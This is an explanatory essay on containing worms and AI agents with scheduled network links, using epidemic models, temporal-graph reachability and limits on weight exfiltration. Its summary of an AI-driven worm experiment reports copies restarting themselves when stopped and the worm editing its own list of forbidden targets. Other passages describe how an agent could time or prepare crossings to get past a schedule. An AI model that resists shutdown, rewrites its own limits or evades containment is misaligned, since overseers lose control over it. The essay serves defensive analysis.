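Dickison, Havlin and Stanley (2012) obtained what looks like a different result in *Epidemics on Interconnected Networks*. They simulated two networks of 10,000 members each, using a model in which recovery brings immunity. Members had an average of six links within the denser network and 1.5 within the sparser one, but only 0.1 links to the other network. An epidemic broke out in the dense network once the infection probability passed 0.035 per step, but the sparse network had only small, isolated clusters of cases until the probability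 reached about 0.0425.

The two results are compatible because Sahneh and colleagues count any probability above zero as infection, while Dickison and colleagues ask whether a sizeable share of the network is affected. In practice, the company needs to know whether the segment on the far side of the link can clear what it receives.

Suppose the package mirror also consists of ten machines, but an automatic system cleans them faster, giving a δ of 0.4. The factor inside the mirror is then 0.6 + 0.27 = 0.87. Twenty steps after a window closes, about 6 percent of the infection that came through is left on average. The next window can bring in more, so the mirror remains at risk until someone cleans the workspace. Long gaps between windows will still keep the mirror clean most of the time, although they don't help the workspace.

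If the mirror recovers as slowly as the workspace, a single crossing can start a second outbreak that continues without further crossings. The timetable then affects only when this happens. If the infection has a 10 percent chance of crossing in each nightly window, it will take ten nights on average to cross, with a 96 percent chance of crossing within 30 nights. Shorter windows may lower the nightly chance and lengthen the wait, but this helps only if the operator finds and removes the infection before it crosses.

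Scheduling the link between segments can end an outbreak by itself in one situation, when neither segment could sustain the infection alone but each keeps reinfecting the other. The two machines are the smallest example, since either one by itself would recover and stay healthy. Dickison and colleagues call such networks strongly coupled and found that epidemics appear in both at once, at infection levels too low to cause an epidemic in either network alone.

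How much the coupling matters depends on the number of links. Sahneh and colleagues joined a network of 500 members to one of 100 and measured when the connection halved the larger network's threshold. With 1 percent of the possible links between the two networks in place, this happened only when the infection in the smaller network was at 92.5 percent of the strength it needed to persist there alone. With 20 percent in place, 5 percent of that strength was enough. A company with a handful of controlled links between its segments is probably closer to the first case, so putting those links on a timetable is unlikely to make up for slow clean-up inside the segments.

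### Taking whole machines offline

An operator could also schedule contact inside a segment by taking individual machines off the network part of the time. Moraes and Ferreira (2026), in *Intermittent quarantine suppresses epidemic spreading beyond simple contact reduction*, compared this with switching individual links. They started from a fixed network in which most members had few links and some had many. For SIS, it had 100,000 members. In one version, each link alternated between on and off. In the other, each machine did, and it could neither infect others nor be infected while off. The on and off periods varied in length but had the same average, so half the links or half the machines were active at any time. The baseline was the same network with half the links or half the machines permanently removed.

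Intermittent links behaved almost exactly like the thinned network. The threshold was nearly the same however the lengths of the periods varied, so the effect depended on the average reduction in contact. Intermittent machines raised the SIS threshold by up to 60 percent over the thinned network and by about 220 percent over the full one. The effect was similarly strong in the model with lasting immunity.

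Moraes and Ferreira explain the difference by what happens to an infected machine. If its links switch on and off separately, about half of them are working at any moment, so it keeps infecting others. If the whole machine goes offline, it can't infect anything but can still recover, so many machines are healthy by the time they reconnect. With recovery rate μ, the chance that a machine recovers during an offline period of length τ is 1 − e^(−μτ), which is 63 percent for a period as long as the average infection and 86 percent for one twice as long.

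Short, regular periods worked best. In a network where every machine had four neighbours, the threshold rose as the average period shortened to half the average recovery time. With very long periods, the result returned to that of the thinned network because some machines stayed online for the whole course of an infection.

The title's claim that this goes "beyond simple contact reduction" is open to question. Moraes and Ferreira say that both versions halve the total contact time. But transmission requires both machines to be online, and two machines that are each independently online half the time are online together only a quarter of the time. If contact time alone determined the threshold, cutting contact time to a quarter would raise the threshold fourfold, more than the 3.2-fold increase they found. Their result shows that having each machine offline half the time works better than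 having each link closed half the time, but not that it works better for the same amount of contact.

A second limitation, which matters when planning a timetable, is that the simulated machines went offline independently and at random. If all the machines in a segment are offline at the same times, for half the time in total, each link still works half the time and the threshold only doubles, as it does with intermittent links. Staggered offline periods should come closer to the simulated result, and they keep part of the segment available at any hour, which staff would probably prefer. Either way, something has to clean the machines while they are offline, such as an automatic reset to a clean copy each time.

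The method also failed on networks where the best-connected machines form a dense core. These machines keep reinfecting one another, and Moraes and Ferreira found that the threshold fell towards zero as the network grew, whether links or whole machines were intermittent. Such a core needs separate treatment. In Wong and Tai's simulation, permanently isolating the best-connected 5 percent of machines in the poorly protected network reduced the infected share from about 95 percent to between 60 and 70 percent. Isolating 1 or 2 percent had almost no effect. The best-connected machines tend to be ones that others depend on, such as a package mirror, so a company can't leave them offline for long. It can clean them more often than the rest, which raises δ where an infection would otherwise spread most.

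## How long and how wide a window an attack needs

A short window should prevent an infection from crossing a link, whereas frequent cleaning deals with one that has already crossed. Premise 3 is that the windows are too short, or let through too little data, for the harm in question. Time and data need separate calculations because some attacks need long contact but almost no data, while others have to move an enormous amount.

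### The chance of a crossing

Suppose malicious software is running on the software company's test system and can attack the production system only while the nightly link is open. In the simplest model, the attack succeeds at a constant rate r. During any brief stretch of open time, its chance of crossing is r multiplied by the length of the stretch, no matter how long it has already been trying. The chance of at least one crossing in n windows of length w is then

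1 − exp(−rnw)

If r = 0.1 per hour, the attack needs ten hours of open time on average. It has about a 1.7 percent chance of crossing during a single ten-minute window. With one such window each night, the chance reaches 50 percent after 42 nights and is over 99 percent after a year, which contains almost 61 hours of open time. With a permanently open link, the attack would have a 91 percent chance of crossing on the first day.

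The schedule therefore raises the average wait from ten hours to 60 days. If staff remove the software after two weeks, there is a 21 percent chance that it has already crossed. Over a permanent link, it would almost certainly have crossed by then. The wait is shorter if several machines carry the software, because the rates of independent attacks add up. With ten machines at the same r, there is a 15 percent chance that at least one copy crosses on the first night.

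Schedules work best against attacks that rarely succeed. If a crossing takes 6,000 hours of contact on average, a permanent link has a 77 percent chance of letting one through within a year, while the nightly window has about a 1 percent chance. Operators rarely know r, and it can jump when someone discovers a new flaw in the software on the far side.

The formula depends only on the total open time, n times w, so twenty windows of 30 seconds are as risky as one of ten minutes. In a real attack, splitting the time can lower or raise the risk. If every attempt needs a minute of preparation that has to start again when the link closes, a ten-minute window leaves nine useful minutes and a 30-second window leaves none. But if the software is ready to attack as soon as the link opens, the number of openings matters more than their length. With a 1 percent chance of success at each opening, the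 attack has a 1 percent chance of succeeding in a night with one window and an 18 percent chance in a night with twenty. An operator who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect has little reason to split the windows.

### Attacks that keep their progress

The constant-rate model assumes that time already spent on an attack brings it no closer to success. In many attacks it does, because each step builds on earlier ones. For example, an attack of this kind might need exactly 30 minutes of contact, whereas a constant-rate attack that needs 30 minutes on average could succeed at any time.

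| Attack | Chance of success after one ten-minute window | After three windows | After 30 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, 30 minutes on average | 28% | 63% | Over 99% |
| Exactly 30 minutes, progress kept | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Exactly 30 minutes, progress lost at each closing | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The length of the window matters much less than whether the attack can keep its progress between windows. If the 30-minute attack has to start over every night, it can never finish in ten-minute windows, but if it can resume, it finishes on the third night.

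An attacker's progress can survive on either side of the link. On the production system, it may be a half-copied file or a program the attacker left behind. Restoring that system from a clean copy each night removes both, but it doesn't remove a password that the attacker read on the first night and stored on the test system. To force the attacker to start over, the company would have to reset the machines on both sides and change any password that crossed the link. If the attacker has already sent the password somewhere else, only changing it helps.

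An agent may be able to do some of the work of an attack while the link is closed. If an attack takes 30 minutes over a permanent connection, the agent might spend five of them exchanging data and the other 25 working out what to do next. It could copy a production machine's settings during Monday's window, study them on Tuesday, and return with a finished plan when the link reopens that night. An operator who measures how long the attack takes over a permanent link would then overestimate how many windows it needs.

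### Software that waits for a connection

Attackers already write software that communicates on a timetable. The October 2025 revision of *Scheduled Transfer* (2017), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, lists 18 examples. The spying program Machete sends stolen data every ten minutes, and ShadowPad has sent data every eight hours. ComRAT sleeps outside office hours, while LightNeuron's operators can set it to send data at night or during the working day. According to MITRE ATT&CK, attackers may do this to blend in with normal traffic or to send data when a connection is available.

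Some of these programs would be more likely than others to catch the company's nightly link. One that tries every ten minutes will make an attempt in every ten-minute window. One that tries every eight hours does so at the same three times each day, and the chance that one of those times falls within the window is only about 2 percent. If none does, the program will miss the link every night until its clock drifts or someone changes its settings. Software that keeps retrying after a failure avoids this problem, and an agent with a command line could record when its connections succeed and connect at the same time on later nights.

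The catalogue entry covers data theft and contact with an attacker's servers. It doesn't cover worms that spread on a schedule, although a timer would work the same way for them.

For detection, it advises looking for transfers that recur at regular intervals, with the same script or destination each time. This is harder on a scheduled link because legitimate traffic follows the same pattern. The company's own systems fetch new versions from the same place at the same time every night. Staff would have to examine the contents and size of the transfers, though they would have only ten minutes of traffic a day to check.

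A worm can also lie dormant after it has spread. Slammer's heavy traffic made it conspicuous, but Moore and colleagues pointed out that a more sophisticated worm might have stopped spreading once it had infected the vulnerable machines, leaving dormant copies on more than 75,000 of them to do harm later. They estimated that just identifying such an attack would probably have taken hours or days, and that many of the infected machines might never have been found. Closing a link during that time would not protect a segment that already holds a dormant copy.

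### How quickly worms cross

Any window long enough for useful work is long enough for worms like Slammer and Code Red. Slammer is also an extreme example of how little contact a worm can need. Moore and colleagues found that the entire worm fitted into one 404-byte packet and didn't need a reply from the machine it attacked. Sending that packet over a 10-megabit-per-second link takes about a third of a millisecond. Code Red was about ten times as large and had to wait for each machine to respond, which slowed it down considerably, but its copies would still have fitted easily into a ten-minute window.

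A worm's speed across the internet can, however, be a poor guide to its speed across one link, because r depends on where the worm searches as well as how fast. Slammer picked addresses at random from roughly 4.3 billion, and in the early phase each copy tried about 4,000 a second on average. A single copy would have taken 12 days on average to hit one particular machine's address, and had about a 0.06 percent chance of hitting it in a ten-minute window. A worm working at the same speed through a block of 256 nearby addresses would finish in less than a tenth of a second.

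A worm that plans each attack with an AI model can be far slower. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe one in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built the worm and released it in an isolated test network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. In each of 15 runs, the worm started as one copy on one machine and ran for seven days without human help. A freely downloadable language model from 2025 chose its actions. The model was small enough to run on a single GPU, the type of processor that usually runs AI models. Because the worm could alter its own code and therefore its own logs, the researchers also inspected the machines directly to see what it had done.

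On average, the worm correctly identified weaknesses on 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, took full control of 23.1 and got copies of itself running on 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. (The 23.1 machines are 70 percent of the network. The paper's figure of 73.8 percent seems to be a share of the 31.3.) The worm reached half the network in about five days. The number of copies grew roughly in a straight line at first, then more slowly as the remaining machines were harder to attack. Only 44 percent of attempts to take control succeeded, but new copies kept retrying machines where earlier ones had failed.

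Twenty copies in seven days is about one every eight hours for all the active copies together, or 0.12 per hour, which is close to the r of 0.1 used above. If all the active copies targeted a single segment behind the company's nightly link and kept the same pace, the worm would have about a 2 percent chance of crossing on any one night.

This crude estimate is probably too low for a worm that can prepare in advance. Guan and colleagues attribute the slow pace to the hundreds of language model calls each target required. Once the worm has gathered what it needs to know about the target, it could do much of that computing while the link is closed. The worm may also improve as it waits. Three of the machines had flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. With published information about those flaws, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

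A closed link could still disable a copy that has already crossed. Twenty-eight of the 33 machines had no GPU, so copies on them had to send their requests to a model running elsewhere. If the only suitable GPU is in the segment the worm came from, the new copy can't plan anything until the next window, a dependence Slammer didn't have. The worm can avoid this dependence by taking over a GPU on the far side and installing the model there. In a separate test of this step, the researchers gave the worm full access to the GPU machines, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

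The experiment's conditions mostly favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one weakness, none ran antivirus or other active defences, and each could reach all the others, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. The network was therefore more like a single segment than several linked ones. The 15 runs also shared 30 GPUs, and the researchers acknowledge that the worm might have spread more slowly if it had started with only one GPU. They still expect such worms to become faster as models and hardware improve, and the model they used was already modest by mid-2026 standards.

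One run that the researchers left out of their results illustrates saved progress. They had accidentally packaged a file containing the network's administrative passwords with the worm's code. The copies found the passwords, shared them and spread rapidly. After 80 hours, the researchers tried to stop every copy but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave across the network. In two other runs, the worm arranged for a copy to restart automatically if someone stopped it, without being instructed to do so.

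The worm also edited a list in its own code of addresses it was not allowed to attack. The change had no effect outside the test network because the researchers enforced containment from the host computers, which the worm couldn't control. A timetable for network access likewise works only if it is enforced from a system the worm can't control.

### How much data fits through a window

When a harm requires moving a lot of data, the operator can limit the window's bandwidth as well as its length. A ten-minute window at 10 megabits per second can carry at most 750 megabytes. The table below applies that limit to several things an attacker might want to move. All the sizes except Slammer's are illustrative.

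| What crosses | Size | Time needed at 10 megabits per second | Ten-minute windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A password with its addressing data | 100 bytes | Less than 0.0001 seconds | 1 |
| The Slammer worm | 404 bytes | About 0.0003 seconds | 1 |
| A million customer records of 200 bytes each | 200 megabytes | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 1 |
| An AI model that fills an 80-gigabyte GPU | 80 gigabytes | About 18 hours | 107 |
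| A very large AI model | 1 terabyte | About 9 days | 1,334 |

With one ten-minute window a night, the one-terabyte model would take more than three and a half years to transfer. Through the company's actual link, which runs at 1 gigabit per second, it would take 14 nights with the same window.

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who obtains them can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's safeguards. A thief keeps whatever part of the weights has already left, so a narrow link can only delay the theft. But a long delay gives the operator many chances to notice. If staff have a 1 percent chance of noticing each night, independently of other nights, a 14-night theft has an 87 percent chance of going undetected. For a theft lasting 1,334 nights, the chance is less than two in a million. On average, staff would notice after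 100 nights, when about 7.5 percent of the weights had left.

A volume limit also restricts what an attacker can bring in. An AI-driven worm that needs a model on the far side must find one there or carry one across. An 80-gigabyte model would take two nights to transfer over the company's 1-gigabit link and 107 nights at 10 megabits per second. The rest of the worm could be small enough to cross on the first night, but it would then have to operate without a model there.

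An attacker can shorten these times by shrinking the data. For instance, storing each weight with 4 bits instead of 8 halves a model's size but somewhat reduces its quality. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can use the entire window. If legitimate transfers fill most of it, the theft either takes longer or interferes with those transfers, which may alert somebody.

### Limits on data leaving an AI company

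At least one AI developer, Anthropic, limits outbound bandwidth for this reason. In a May 2025 report on its stricter security standard, ASL-3, the company described "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the model weights. Because the weights are so large, stealing them should create unusual traffic that security systems can detect and block. Anthropic aims to lower the limits until even an attacker who has otherwise thoroughly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before anyone noticed.

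The report gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. It describes the measure as more experimental than most of the company's other controls, and gives no date for sufficiently low limits beyond "over time". The security standard covers criminal groups and corporate spies, among others, but excludes attackers with the resources of a state. Anthropic also reported that to set the limits, it had to find out how data were leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

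Another control in the report gives employees temporary access to the weights, much like a scheduled link. They must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the permission expires automatically after a limited period.

AI companies find it hard to set tight outbound limits because replies to customers have to leave too. Suppose a data centre sends out 200 gigabytes of replies a day, and its limit is 250 gigabytes to allow for busy days. An attacker who uses only the spare 50 gigabytes could remove a one-terabyte model in 20 days. Using the full 250 gigabytes would cut this to four days, but customers would stop getting replies, which would surely lead someone to investigate. If the company spread the same traffic over ten data centres and gave each a tenth of the limit, an attacker using only the spare capacity at one of them would need 200 days.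 The protection therefore depends more on the gap between normal traffic and the limit than on the limit alone.

The replies could also carry stolen data if an attacker managed to replace or add to them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a system that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights, and the company had built a prototype by October 2026. Its stated purpose is to ensure the integrity of the outputs, but it might also expose a reply that contained something else. The roadmap doesn't mention bandwidth limits, though the public version omits some security details.

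Anthropic is also considering more complete separation. In its 2025 report, it described bandwidth controls as a step towards air-gapped networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary to protect the weights. In the May 2026 roadmap, it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to find out how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. The prototypes lacked equally strict physical security, so they are better evidence of how isolation affects work than of how well it prevents theft.

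A volume limit protects model weights well because they are very large and of little use in small pieces. A video archive can also be very large, but a thief can pick out the most damaging recordings. For customer records, the harm grows with the number stolen, so a limit caps the loss per night. At 750 megabytes a night and 200 bytes per record, however, that cap is 3.75 million records, which is more than many companies have. An operator would need a much lower limit, and the link might then be too slow for its normal work.

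Small secrets can leak through any practical limit. A description of how a company trains its models might fill only a few pages but be worth a great deal to a competitor. The limit doesn't stop harmful commands either, since an instruction to delete a database or make a payment is equally short however many records it affects. Even if the company slowed its link to 1 kilobit per second, the link could carry 185 copies of Slammer in a ten-minute window.

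## How the order of openings decides what can be reached

A short command that gets through one scheduled link can wait on the far side until the next link opens, so it may travel from the agent's workspace to the production system even though no link connects them directly. Premise 4 is that the operator knows everything a worm or agent can reach over the whole schedule. This requires following routes across several links, and whether a route works depends on the order in which its links open.

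### Routes that need the right order

Computer scientists describe a network with a timetable as a temporal graph. It consists of vertices, links between them and, for each link, a list of the times when it is open. In the software company's network, the vertices are the four segments.

A time-respecting path is a route whose links open in the order a traveller needs them. Enright, Meeks and Skerman (2019), in *Assigning times to minimise reachability in temporal graphs*, distinguish strict paths, where each link must open later than the one before it, from weak paths, where successive links may also open at the same time. The reachable set of a vertex consists of the vertex itself and every other vertex it can reach by a time-respecting path. If links are two-way and never close, this set is everything connected to the vertex.

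Suppose that on a single night the link between B and C opens at 1:00 and the link between A and B opens at 2:00. A can reach B, and B can reach C, but A can't reach C, because anything that leaves A arrives at B after the link to C has closed. Reach is therefore not transitive when links open on a timetable. Molter, Renken and Zschoche (2021) point out in *Temporal Reachability Minimization* that it isn't symmetric either. On the same night, C can reach A through B, even though A can't reach C. Takashita traces the study of such effects to at least 2002, to work by Kempe and colleagues.

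According to *Structural Lemmas on Temporal Connectivity* (2026), who can reach whom depends only on the order in which the links at each vertex open, so moving the two windows to 1:00 and 1:20 would change nothing for A, B and C. The number of links is a poor guide to who can reach whom. In the company's network, exactly one link joins the first two segments to the last two at any time of night (a count known as the temporal cut), whatever the order of the windows.

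### Two hours or 46 hours

Suppose the company opens its links in order from workspace to production. The link between the workspace and the mirror opens at 1:00, the one between the mirror and the test system at 2:00, and the one between the test system and production at 3:00. A worm that is in the workspace at midnight can cross each link as it opens and reach production at 3:00.

Suppose the links open in the reverse order, with the workspace link at 3:00, the middle link at 2:00 and the production link at 1:00. The worm enters the mirror at 3:00 on the first night, an hour after the middle link opened. It then has to wait 23 hours to enter the test system and another 23 hours to enter production. The journey now takes 46 hours and spans three nights, although each link is still open for ten minutes a night.

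The reversed order gives staff almost two more days to find the worm, but it doesn't contain the worm. *Realizing temporal graphs from fastest travel times* (2023) defines a periodic temporal graph as one in which every link's opening times repeat after a fixed interval, here 24 hours. If an infection persists and crosses whenever it can, each link on its route delays it by at most one more night. It will eventually reach everything connected to its starting point, and the order of openings affects only how long that takes.

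The reversed order that delays a worm also speeds up travel in the opposite direction. Customer data stolen from production can reach the workspace in two hours, compared with 46 under the forward order. For any three separate opening times, the two journeys add up to 48 hours, because each journey has two waits between links, and a wait of d hours in one direction means a wait of 24 − d hours in the other. The operator therefore has to decide which direction is more dangerous. Legitimate releases also travel from workspace to production, and the reversed order delays them just as much as a worm.

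The same work on travel times studies the general problem of deciding whether a repeating timetable exists that produces a given set of fastest travel times between all pairs of vertices. For the company, no repeating timetable makes the fastest travel time 46 hours in both directions.

The figures also assume that the worm can move on within an hour of arriving. Suppose each new copy instead needs 90 minutes before it can attack another segment. Under the forward order, the worm then misses the 2:00 window on the first night and the 3:00 window on the second, and takes 50 hours to reach production. Under the reversed order it still takes 46 hours, so the forward order is now slightly safer. A worm as slow as the one Guan and colleagues built, which produced a new copy about every eight hours, would show the same pattern, but a fast worm like Slammer would not.

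If all three windows open at 1:00, the speed of the worm matters even more. A slow worm crosses one link a night and needs 48 hours. A fast one can cross all three links in the same ten minutes. Kutner and Larios-Jones (2023) study both strict and weak paths in *Temporal Reachability Dominating Sets* and note that instantaneous spread is unrealistic for a disease but realistic in some computer networks. The operator should therefore plan for weak paths. Enright and colleagues observe that, for weak paths, some timetable with separate opening times is always at least as good as the best one with shared times.

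### A reset between openings

Delay helps much more if something cleans the segments while the worm waits. Suppose the company resets the mirror and the test system to clean copies at noon every day, and the reset always works.

Under the reversed order, the worm enters the mirror at 3:00, and the reset at noon removes it. The mirror is therefore clean when the middle link opens at 2:00 the next night. The workspace infects the mirror again an hour later, and the cycle repeats, so the worm never reaches the test system. Under the forward order, the worm is in production by 3:00, nine hours before the reset.

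A reset contains the worm only if it happens after the worm reaches a segment and before the next link opens. The reversed order leaves almost 23 hours for the reset, and the forward order leaves less than one. The company could keep the forward order if it reset the mirror at 1:30 and the test system at 2:30, but both resets would have to finish on time every night.

Useful data need time-respecting paths too. If the agent leaves finished code in the mirror at 3:00, the noon reset deletes it before the test system can collect it. If the reset leaves the stored packages in place, an infected package can survive as well. The company could have someone check the new code in the morning and put only approved versions back after the reset. The protection then depends on the quality of that check as well as on the timetable.

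Theorists model this kind of clean-up by limiting how long a traveller may wait at a vertex. *Efficient Computation of Optimal Temporal Walks under Waiting-Time Constraints* (2019) gives every vertex a minimum and maximum waiting time. In the company's network, any maximum between one and 23 hours has the same effect as the noon reset, because it allows the waits in the forward order but not those in the reversed order.

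Such limits can make routes much harder to find. *Parameterized Restless Temporal Path* (2025) reports that if a route may visit each vertex only once, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Fast methods exist if the route may return to a vertex, according to *The Complexity of Finding Temporal Separators under Waiting Time Constraints* (2021). The once-only rule suits diseases that leave people immune, or machines that staff patch after an infection. A segment restored from a clean copy can usually catch the worm again, so the easier version applies to resets.

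### Choosing the best order

Three links can open in six orders. The workspace and production links share no segment, so a worm's reach depends only on whether each of them opens before or after the middle link, which leaves four cases. The table shows how many segments the worm can infect in each case, counting the one it starts in, if the noon resets work and the worm starts the evening before.

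| Order of the windows | Starting in the workspace | In the mirror | In the test system | In production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward (workspace link, middle link, production link) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Middle link last | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Middle link first | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Reversed (production link, middle link, workspace link) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Enright and colleagues ask which order makes the largest reachable set as small as possible. Here, opening the middle link last limits a worm to three segments wherever it starts. No order can do better, because the mirror and the test system each have two neighbours, and a worm that starts in either one will always reach both of its neighbours.

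If the company mainly fears its agent, it may prefer the reversed order to the one with the smallest worst case. The reversed order confines anything from the workspace to the mirror, but lets an infection in production reach all four segments. Opening the middle link first also stops anything from the workspace at the mirror, and it lets outside packages travel from the mirror to production in one night. *Recognizing and Realizing Temporal Reachability Graphs* (2025) describes a similar problem studied by Kempe and colleagues, who looked for one opening time per link that would let a chosen vertex reach everything in one set and nothing in another.

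Outbreaks can also start in several places at once. Kutner and Larios-Jones cite the coronavirus as motivation, since it had entered the United Kingdom independently at least 1,300 times by June 2020. They look for timetables that maximize the number of initial infections needed to reach the whole network. In the company's network, opening the middle link last is again the best choice, because no single segment can then infect all the others. But two infections, one in the workspace and one in production, can still reach everything.

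Enright and colleagues had livestock markets in mind. Authorities can hardly forbid farmers to trade, but they may be able to change the dates of sales so that a disease reaches fewer farms. The order can make a very large difference. Suppose ten servers are all linked to one another and each has nine workstations, making 100 machines. A worm on any server can reach all 100 if the links between servers open first, but no machine can reach more than 19 if the workstation links open first. Enright and colleagues prove that when each link has its own window, there is always a best order that opens the links to dead ends before all others.

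Finding the best order for an arbitrary network is NP-complete, but several common layouts are easier. If every link carries data in only one direction and the links never form a loop, the operator can open the links furthest downstream first, so that nothing can cross more than one link per cycle. If the company's three links carried data only towards production, the reversed order would limit each segment to reaching its immediate neighbour. For trees, which are networks without loops, the calculation time grows in proportion to the number of vertices if the permitted reach is small.

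For a long row of segments, the smallest possible worst case is four segments reached, however long the row is. The operator achieves this by numbering the links along the row and opening all the odd ones, then all the even ones. Each segment has at most one odd link and one even link, so an infection can at most double in each round, from one segment to two, then four. The same argument applies to other networks: if the operator can divide the links into c groups so that no two links in a group meet at the same segment, opening the groups one after another limits the reachable set to 2^c segments. With no reset between cycles, however, a worm in a long row advances two segments a night in each direction.

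These cases stop being easy when several links must open together, for example because one firewall rule controls them all. The problem is then NP-complete even for one-way networks without loops in which no group contains more than three links. Restrictions on when a group may open, such as a backup job that must run at night, can make the problem hard even for separate rows of five vertices. If every link has its own window and no segment has more than three links, a fast approximation method finds an order whose largest reachable set is at most four times the smallest possible.

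### Postponing a window or cancelling it

A company that can't rebuild its timetable may prefer to change a few windows. Suppose the company normally uses the forward order, without resets, and suspects a worm in the workspace. It could postpone that night's workspace window from 1:00 to 2:30, or cancel the middle window at 2:00. Either change delays the worm's entry into production from 3:00 on the first night to 3:00 on the second. But cancelling the middle window leaves the test system without new versions for a day, while postponing the workspace window lets all three transfers take place.

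In *Optimizing Reachability Sets in Temporal Graphs by Delaying*, Deligkas and Potapov (2020) favour postponing openings because deleting them can isolate parts of a network, and deleting all of them stops the spread but makes the network useless. If the operator may postpone any number of openings, each by no more than a fixed limit, their fast method makes the reachable set as small as possible. It goes through the timetable in order and postpones, as far as the limit allows, every opening through which the worm would reach a new vertex. If the operator may postpone only a certain number of openings, the problem becomes NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems).

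They also study merging, which moves several consecutive openings to the same time. If x reaches y at step 1 and y reaches z at step 2, moving both openings to step 2 prevents x from reaching z, but only under strict paths. On the company's network, merging would let a fast worm spread in minutes as far as it previously spread in an hour.

Molter and colleagues compared postponing openings with deleting them when the operator may change at most k openings and wants the worm to reach at most r vertices. Both problems can be solved quickly on networks without loops. On general networks, both are hard even if k is small and there are only two time steps. Surprisingly, deleting remains hard when r is small, but postponing takes time proportional to r! × k × the size of the timetable. For r = 5, r! is 120, and for r = 10 it is about 3.6 million.

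Their method for postponing starts with the infected vertex and checks whether k postponements can confine the worm to it. If not, it produces a short list of other vertices, at least one of which the worm will reach whatever the operator does. The method adds each in turn and checks again, up to a total of r vertices. The lists stay short because a postponed link still opens, so if the worm reaches a vertex early enough, postponements can't protect the neighbours whose links open later.

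If the operator only wants to keep one segment from reaching one other, cancelling is easier. Berman showed in 1996 that there is a fast way to find the smallest number of links to delete, as the work on temporal separators notes, although finding the smallest number of vertices to remove is NP-hard. (Takashita lists the deletion of single openings among the hard problems too, but this seems to be a mistake, since a standard network-flow calculation solves it.)

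Postponing a window can also open a route. In one of Deligkas and Potapov's examples, a single postponement lets x reach z at step 2 instead of step 5, while z can no longer reach x. Suppose the company uses the reversed order with noon resets, and staff move the middle window from 2:00 to 3:30 to finish a job. A worm that entered the mirror at 3:00 can then get into the test system at 3:30. If staff also move the production window from 1:00 to 4:00, the worm reaches production the same night. Each change looks harmless to staff who consider only the link they are rescheduling.

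Clocks and firewalls can cause similar problems. *Maximizing Reachability via Shifting of Temporal Paths* (2026) mentions work by Enright, Larios-Jones, Meeks and Pettersson on reach when some opening times may be wrong by up to δ in either direction. Computing reach under these conditions is intractable in general. A company with few links can avoid the problem by leaving wide gaps between openings. Ten-minute windows that start an hour apart have 50 minutes between them, so they stay in order as long as each moves by less than 25 minutes.

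The operator must also get useful data through in time. *Optimizing Distances for Multi-Broadcast in Temporal Graphs* (2026) describes Kutner and Sommer's result that deciding whether postponements can get every passenger to their own destination by their own deadline is NP-complete, even with only two time steps. A large company that needs security updates to arrive by certain hours may face the same difficulty.

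### What an administrator can work out by hand

The theorems about choosing, postponing and deleting openings use basic models which assume that whatever reaches a vertex is ready to leave at the next time step and crosses every open link with certainty. These models therefore describe a worst case and don't estimate how likely a worm is to cross. Molter and colleagues allow for different travel times, but Enright and colleagues leave minimum and maximum waiting times to future work.

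The other assumption is that the timetable doesn't repeat. Enright and colleagues use a single list of openings, as does the work on postponing and deleting. Their limits on reach apply to a nightly schedule only if something removes the infection between nights, or if the operator needs the limit to hold for just one night. In the company's network, resetting the two middle segments is enough, because the workspace and production have only one link each and can't pass an infection anywhere new. In a network with loops or branches, more segments may need resetting.

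For a few segments, an administrator can avoid both assumptions by following the timetable on paper:

1. List all openings and resets in order of time, and mark the segment where the worm starts.
2. At each opening, if one end of the link has a mark, mark the other end too.
3. At each reset, erase the segment's mark but note that the worm was there.
4. Continue through further nights until one begins with the same marks as an earlier night.

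The marks and notes together show everything the worm could reach. If windows overlap, the administrator should treat their links as open at the same time and repeat the second step until no new marks appear. To allow for a slow worm, the administrator can treat a newly marked segment as able to infect others only after the necessary delay, and has to keep track of these delays from one night to the next.

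With four possible starting points and six orders, the company needs 24 such runs, or 16 if it ignores the order of the two outer links. Five links have 120 orders and ten have about 3.6 million, and an ordinary computer can check all of these for a network of this size. Twenty links have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, too many to try one by one. The general hardness results therefore matter little to a company with a few controlled links. However, the administrator has to repeat the calculation whenever someone adds a link, moves a window or skips a reset.

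## What an inspection at one moment misses

An administrator who traces a timetable on paper has to trust that the links open only at the listed times. Inspecting the network can help check this, but the result depends on when the administrator looks. If the software company's three ten-minute windows fall at separate times of night, all its links are closed for 1,410 of the 1,440 minutes in a day. An administrator who inspects at a random moment will therefore find the segments disconnected about 98 percent of the time, even though a worm in the workspace may reach production within hours. An operator who relies on such inspections doesn't meet premise 4, which requires knowing everything a worm or agent can reach over the whole schedule.

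### Three ways to count the links across a boundary

Takashita measures how much an inspection can miss when an operator wants to keep two parts of a network apart. The instantaneous cut is the number of links between the two parts that are open at one moment, which is all an inspector can see. The temporal cut is the number of different links between them that open at any time in a stated period. An operator who doesn't know when each link opens has to block every link in the temporal cut permanently, but one who knows the schedule can block each link only while it is open. The average number of blocks in place then equals the average instantaneous cut.

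Takashita's smallest example has four machines, numbered 0 to 3, and a boundary that separates machines 0 and 1 from machines 2 and 3. In one version, permanent links join the machines in a ring. In the other, links 0–1 and 2–3 are open in even steps, and links 0–2 and 1–3 are open in odd steps.

| | Permanent ring | Alternating links |
|---|---|---|
| Open links across the boundary in even steps | 2 | 0 |
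| Open links across the boundary in odd steps | 2 | 2 |
| Temporal cut | 2 | 2 |
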